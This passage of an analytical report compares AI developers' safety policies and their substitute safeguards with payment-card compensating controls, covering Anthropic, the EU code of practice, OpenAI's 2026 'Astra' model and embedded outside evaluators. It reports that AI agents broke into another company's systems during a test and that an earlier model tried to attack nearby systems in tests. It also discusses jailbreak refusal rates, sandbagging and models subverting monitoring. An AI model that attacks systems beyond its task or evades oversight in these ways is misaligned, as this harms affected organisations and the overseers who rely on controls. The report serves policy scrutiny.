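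Anthropic may have used the clause without saying so, because the clause didn't explicitly require it to publish an interim plan. If the company had sent some questions to an older model for a month, outsiders might never have learned of it. Still, there is no public example showing how strictly Anthropic would have read "same level of assurance".

### Changing the requirement instead

Version 2.2 also narrowed the scope of the security standard eight days before Anthropic activated the standard. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded from that scope only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones.

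A footnote defined a "sophisticated" insider as one who had lasting access to systems that process the model's weights, or who could request temporary access. An engineer of ordinary ability who worked on those systems every day therefore counted as sophisticated. The standard still covered employees without such access, who would find it harder to steal the weights.

Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained it in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addressed involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model's weights. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing the weights didn't significantly affect the risk. For its other ASL-3 threshold, models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher,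 Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself.

The argument about weapons is only partly convincing. Having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely, but it doesn't limit the damage. If one engineer copied the weights and posted them online, many people would have an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic wanted to prevent.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected mainly to the timing. He accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic would have failed the older version. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it would keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders, which suggests that they were unfinished. But it already required two people to authorize access to the weights and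 had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them, and both measures would hinder a lone engineer.

Anthropic could have kept the requirement and offered those two measures as a substitute for whatever was missing. The chief executive would then have had to approve them as giving the same level of assurance and share the plan with the board. Anthropic narrowed the requirement instead, so it no longer needed a substitute.

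Changing the rule was in one respect more open than using a substitute would have been, because Anthropic published the new wording and its reasons, and critics could assess them. But this kind of change involves no equivalence test. The shop with the unpatched server can't shorten the list of attackers that PCI DSS is meant to stop. The closest it can come is to give the flaw a lower risk ranking, and its assessor can reject the justification.

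In version 2.2, Anthropic also said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

### What version 3 kept and what it dropped

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, removing the interim-measures clause and the unconditional promise to hold back a model that lacked its required safeguards. The comparison below uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

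| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| If a safeguard is not in place | Use an interim measure, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Track noteworthy departures from the described safeguards and report them, usually in the next Risk Report |
| Test for a temporary departure | Same level of assurance | None stated |
| Training more capable models | Pause until the security standard is in place | Delay promised only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
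| Trusted users | Alternative controls with equivalent assurance | Access controls remain among the protections that Anthropic promises to maintain or improve |
| Outside review | Yearly check of procedures | The same, plus a review of some Risk Reports |

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. It promises to maintain those safeguards or report noteworthy changes. It says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk, but explicitly excludes temporary ones from that statement.

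The developer with the unfinished chemistry filters has a temporary gap in its safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have required it to find a substitute as good as the filters. Under version 3.4, if its last report included the filters among its safeguards and it then switched them off for six weeks, it would have to report the lapse if noteworthy, but could do so afterwards. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so a long lapse would be hard to reconcile with its policy.

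Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and become more interested in competitiveness. And a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which called its own highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

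Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time magazine more bluntly that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These are reasons to drop promises about future levels of safeguards, but they don't explain why Anthropic dropped the test for substitutes at ASL-3, a level it says it managed to implement alone and at reasonable cost. Perhaps it thought the test was no longer needed, since the ASL-3 safeguards were running and it had never fully defined the next level. Anthropic also now considers a list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. Without a fixed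 list, a developer has less need for a rule about departing from it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance but accused it of breaking promises that others had relied on. In a follow-up post, he described the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so that everything depends on trusting the company.

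That description fits much of the policy, but a plan can still produce results. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to report them through its bug bounty program. It finished in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). However, Anthropic chose the goal itself and also judged whether it had met it.

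In this report's terms, version 3 mostly replaces substitution with risk acceptance, so Anthropic no longer has to build something as good as the missing safeguard. Instead, it describes the remaining risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify it, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must also approve Anthropic's report. A frank account of a gap can be more useful to outsiders than an unchecked claim of equivalence.

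### Who can check Anthropic's account

Under version 3.4, an outside reviewer has to examine a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and shouldn't get all its income from companies like Anthropic. It also needs the Trust's approval and publishes its findings. These conditions are stricter than those the card industry sets for its assessors.

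In an early example of such a review, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 report, with access to an unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which Anthropic's report had not concluded.

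Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's review, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

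Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document dated the day before said Anthropic's newest released model did not seem to have met it. The policy applies the label "highly capable" to models, while Anthropic based its announcement on its overall rate of progress. Under a strict reading, the first compulsory outside review might therefore not be due until Anthropic decides that a particular model has met the threshold.

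### The EU code's alternative measures

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, still has a clause on substitutes. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as a possible source of "systemic risk".

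Under this chapter, a developer sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. An appendix groups security measures under broad objectives, such as protecting the weights of unreleased models. A developer that departs from a listed measure must use an alternative that achieves the same objective. One listed measure, for example, is to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a particular kind of security chip. A developer whose cloud provider keeps keys in separate, locked-down hardware could argue that this protects the weights just as well.

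The developer can use an alternative even if no constraint prevents it from using the original measure. The code mentions a company's organization and computer systems only as examples of possible reasons for an alternative. The clause resembles the customized approach in PCI DSS but is looser, because the developer doesn't have to show that the alternative is at least as strong as the measure it replaces. One objective covers many measures, so a developer could replace a strong measure with a weaker one and argue that the other measures still achieve the objective.

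The code is stricter than Anthropic's policy in at least one way, because it requires a signatory's security goal to cover insiders, although the signatory has considerable freedom to decide how much protection against them is enough. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy, so dropping the interim clause didn't change its obligations under the code.

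A developer must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model that justifies each alternative by explaining how it achieves the objective. The public may see only a summary. The justification is roughly what a company writes in its PCI DSS worksheet, but no outside assessor has to confirm it before the model goes on sale.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let a government body challenge a developer's substitute safeguard, which Anthropic's own policy never did.

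These powers work better for checking some substitutes than others. If a developer sends chemistry questions to an older model, an evaluator with access to the system can try to get around the switch. But questioning a model reveals almost nothing about who can copy its weights, so for alternative security measures the Commission would have to rely mostly on the developer's own documents unless it obtained deeper access. The powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how strictly the Commission will judge developers' justifications.

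### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois will require outside audits of advanced AI developers from 2028. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for US legislation, including testing and auditing, and says that independent evaluators have already begun working inside Anthropic.

How much an audit reveals about a substitute safeguard will depend on what the auditor has to judge. An auditor who only compares a developer's conduct with its published policy could have caught Anthropic breaking the promise of equal assurance in version 2.2, but could not hold it to that promise under version 3.4. To find out whether the older model keeps the nerve agent recipe from users, the auditor would have to attack the system, much as a card assessor tries to connect to the shop's server from an office computer. The developer's influence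 over the choice of auditor would also matter, as the polluting plants' influence did in Gujarat.

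## OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, put through the payment-card worksheet

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to do with Astra, a model that might be too dangerous for the company's existing safeguards because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic had once written its interim-measures clause for this sort of situation, but OpenAI's policy had no clause on substitute safeguards. OpenAI paused part of its work and built new safeguards. Less than four weeks after its first warning, it announced that they were good enough for release.

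### What the policy required of a Critical model

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI systems that speed up AI research. A High model makes an existing danger much worse, and OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards while developing it.

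A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new type of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's instruction for such a model was to "halt further development" until it had "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume development once it has decided what the safeguards should be, even if it hasn't finished building them. But a separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development, so specifying them would not be enough.

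Version 2 of OpenAI's framework contains no standard for the Critical level. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards for the High level, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but OpenAI warned that these were not a checklist. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that version 2 brought stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted that year, called even the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance would suffice.

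A group of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a model warrants them, but it doesn't need any outsider's approval.

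### From the first warning to the release plan

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not one of the models involved. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

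OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

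On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run, although smaller runs continued. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stricter security requirements. Some work on Astra already met them, and a significant number of other tasks remained paused until they met the requirements too.

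OpenAI also said it would "evolve" its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already under way.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) presents the framework as a promise to pause development at the Critical threshold. This promise probably did not cause the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it probably began by 4 August, before the company had concluded that Astra might be Critical. The decision to stop Astra work that fell short of the new controls fits the promise better, because OpenAI announced it together with the warning.

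OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model. In expert-led tests, Astra had built an attack that broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI said it would release the model soon, but that at first only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber abilities. A program called Daybreak Blue would later extend access to more people who defend computer systems.

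### Filling in the six boxes

The entries below follow the six boxes of the card industry's worksheet. They come from the framework and OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, none of which uses the term "compensating control". OpenAI promised more about its tests in Astra's system card, a technical report that accompanies a model's release, so the system card may fill some of the gaps.

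| Box | What OpenAI had published by 1 September |
|---|---|
| Constraints | |
| Definition of compensating controls | During development: stronger isolation for tasks that run code written by the model, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. For release: training Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, software that detects misuse, stricter treatment of higher-risk accounts, limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions. |
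| Objective | Original control: (blank). New safeguards: prevent malicious users from developing or carrying out serious attacks with Astra, and quickly contain harmful actions that Astra takes without authorization. |
| Identified risk | Malicious users might attack well-defended systems with Astra, or Astra might cause harm without anyone asking it to. OpenAI gave no estimate of the risk that remained with its safeguards running. |
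| Validation | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of solving a task, Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did. A new round of jailbreak testing was still under way. |
| Maintenance | A team available at all hours investigates new jailbreaks. In OpenAI's research systems, monitoring should produce an alert within 30 minutes of picking up a concern. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an apparent serious breach is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI gave no date for reviewing the safeguards as a whole. |

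The constraints box is blank because OpenAI didn't claim that anything prevented it from meeting a requirement. Moving research tasks to more secure systems took time, but OpenAI said it paused the tasks that weren't ready. The shop in the earlier example kept its unpatched server running behind a firewall, while OpenAI's approach was closer to switching the server off until somebody could patch it, which doesn't require a compensating control.

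Half of the objective box is blank for a different reason, which is that OpenAI had published no set of Critical safeguards for the new ones to replace. It had a general aim, to minimize the risk of severe harm, whereas the shop could say what the missing patch would have done. An assessor would therefore have nothing specific to compare the new safeguards with in a "similar level of defense" test.

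The validation box looks the fullest, but its results mostly show that Astra behaved better than Sol, which doesn't establish that Astra behaved well enough. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to set a threshold for how well each safeguard must work. Its announcements gave no threshold for refusals, so a reader can't tell whether 91.5% was good enough.

Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in those tests. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once in eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and the attacker would also have to avoid the software that detects misuse. The figure therefore covers only one layer of protection and probably overstates the chance of getting past all of them. An assessor would want the success rate against the complete system.

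The temptation tests give better evidence about Astra itself, because OpenAI ran them without the cyber safeguards that would normally block an attack. However, OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests, and zero attempts in 20 tests would be much weaker evidence than zero in 2,000. A model might also behave differently when it is being tested, which the framework lists as a research concern called "sandbagging".

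Little of the published evidence had come from outsiders by then. In August OpenAI said that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test Astra's capabilities. In its September announcement, OpenAI mentioned outside testers trying to get past the safeguards but did not report their findings separately. By contrast, the assessor for the shop's worksheet personally tried to connect to the server from ten office computers.

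### Whether OpenAI substituted anything

OpenAI could reasonably say that it met its own requirement and substituted nothing. The framework required adequate safeguards for a Critical model but didn't prescribe particular ones. OpenAI identified two ways in which Astra might cause severe harm, built protections against both, and paused work that fell short. Its best evidence is that it kept the large training run on hold until the new requirements were in place, although it said the changes had caused costly delays.

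The duty to halt development doesn't necessarily contradict this reading. OpenAI formally designated Astra Critical on 1 September. By then it had set stricter requirements, so it could argue that it had already specified what a Critical model needed. However, the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI *expects* to become Critical. If the duty began only at formal designation, a company could postpone it by taking longer over its tests. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it did this, but it already had enough evidence to act on 7 August.

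The other reading is that OpenAI wrote the standard while it was building the model. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before reaching this point, but it linked its September designation to the April 2025 version, which had no Critical standard. It defined its new security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, while some training and testing of Astra continued. On 18 August it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

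A developer in that position can fit the standard to the safeguards it has built, perhaps without meaning to. The shop can't do this because the PCI Security Standards Council wrote the patching requirement before the till software crashed. If OpenAI had no fixed requirement in early August, no one could have judged whether its new safeguards were equivalent to what the framework required.

The published dates support the second reading, though not conclusively. The framework required OpenAI to specify a Critical standard, not to publish one, and OpenAI may have had a detailed internal version before August. Rules written in a hurry can also be strict. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which is a substantial amount for a safeguard.

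Astra is not a clear example of a compensating control on either reading. If OpenAI met its requirement directly, it didn't need a substitute. If it was still writing the requirement, there was nothing definite to substitute for.

### The autumn without a new framework

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal duties, including those under the EU AI Act, but OpenAI still relies on the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

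OpenAI did publish parts of a new approach on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It wanted this documentation to become safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI offered early guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

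In October, OpenAI revised a different document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

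In that November post, OpenAI said that its decisions about whether protections were sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Version 2 of the framework made that group responsible for assessing the safeguards for every release the framework covered. If "may" makes the review optional, OpenAI has loosened an internal check, but the wording could also be careless.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

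On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its second model with a Critical cybersecurity rating, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI said its researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes.

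OpenAI can't rely on GPT-6 Cyber refusing to write attacks, because its customers need it to write them. It has to rely more on vetting those customers, much as Anthropic vets a laboratory before relaxing its biology filters. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required "equivalent levels of assurance" when vetting took the place of filters. Under OpenAI's framework, trusted access is one of several ways to show that a model is safe enough, and OpenAI doesn't have to compare it with the refusals it replaces.

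Around the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They also wanted common industry standards, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. If companies agreed on those standards in advance, a developer could no longer write its own while training a model.

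### Documents that would settle it

The most useful document would be OpenAI's internal Critical standard, if it has one, with the date of every change. A detailed standard from before 7 August would strongly support the view that OpenAI met an existing requirement. If OpenAI finished it between 7 and 28 August, it at least had a standard before it restarted the large run. If OpenAI set the thresholds only after Astra's test results, the second reading would be hard to reject.

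Under the framework, OpenAI should also have a Safeguards Report on Astra. This report matches each way severe harm could happen with the protections against it and assesses the remaining risk, so it could fill much of the "identified risk" box. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation would show whether anyone objected, because OpenAI has promised to record the group's decisions and reasons. Employees, but not the public, can ask for a summary.

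A log of all training and testing involving Astra between 6 August and 1 September would show how much of its development actually stopped. "Smaller-scale" training could mean a few safety experiments or most of the ordinary work on the model.

Some of this may become public in other ways, such as through a summary of the report that the EU code requires from OpenAI. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lawsuits can make internal documents public, as the banks' case against TJX did, but the assessment of CardSystems stayed under seal.

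### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could read such documents without waiting for a lawsuit. In September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for such assessments, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives a developer time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it also delays bad news about the developer.

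OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet final |
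| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, who use the findings to make improvements |

These arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had heard outside auditors negotiating small improvements in access during the week he left. He said he had asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all after Altman's public commitment.

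Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to and approve Transluce's staff. Some control is reasonable when visitors can see unreleased models and security systems, just as a card assessor needs the shop's permission to enter the server room. But if the shop chose which employees the assessor could interview, it might exclude one who knows that nobody reads the alerts.

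Transluce is in one respect more independent than a typical card assessor, because it accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but it still depends on OpenAI's goodwill for a longer assessment planned for 2027. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug and improve its models. The card industry's rules don't let assessors assess controls they helped build, so by the same standard someone else should check the result of Goodfire's work.

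Apollo's work is the closest to an assessor's. Apollo will test four specific claims, including that if a model tried to subvert its developers' controls, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable. Evidence can prove such a claim wrong. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand that a finding be cut merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

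The four assessments would leave much of Astra's worksheet unverified. They focus on whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring works. None appears to cover whether a malicious customer could get Astra to produce an attack, or whether the new network isolation works. Mowshowitz adds that none of the evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the main part of a card assessor's work.

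They also started too late to influence the September decision. A card assessor tests a control before the merchant reports the requirement as met, but OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient more than two months before it announced the agreements. The evaluators can publish criticism, but the published terms give them no power to stop a release.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review release decisions, and the board can reverse them. Transluce will send the committee a complete, unredacted report, but the public version can't include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. For those models, the committee will be in roughly the position of an acquirer reading an assessor's report, except that the committee belongs to the same organization as the company being assessed.
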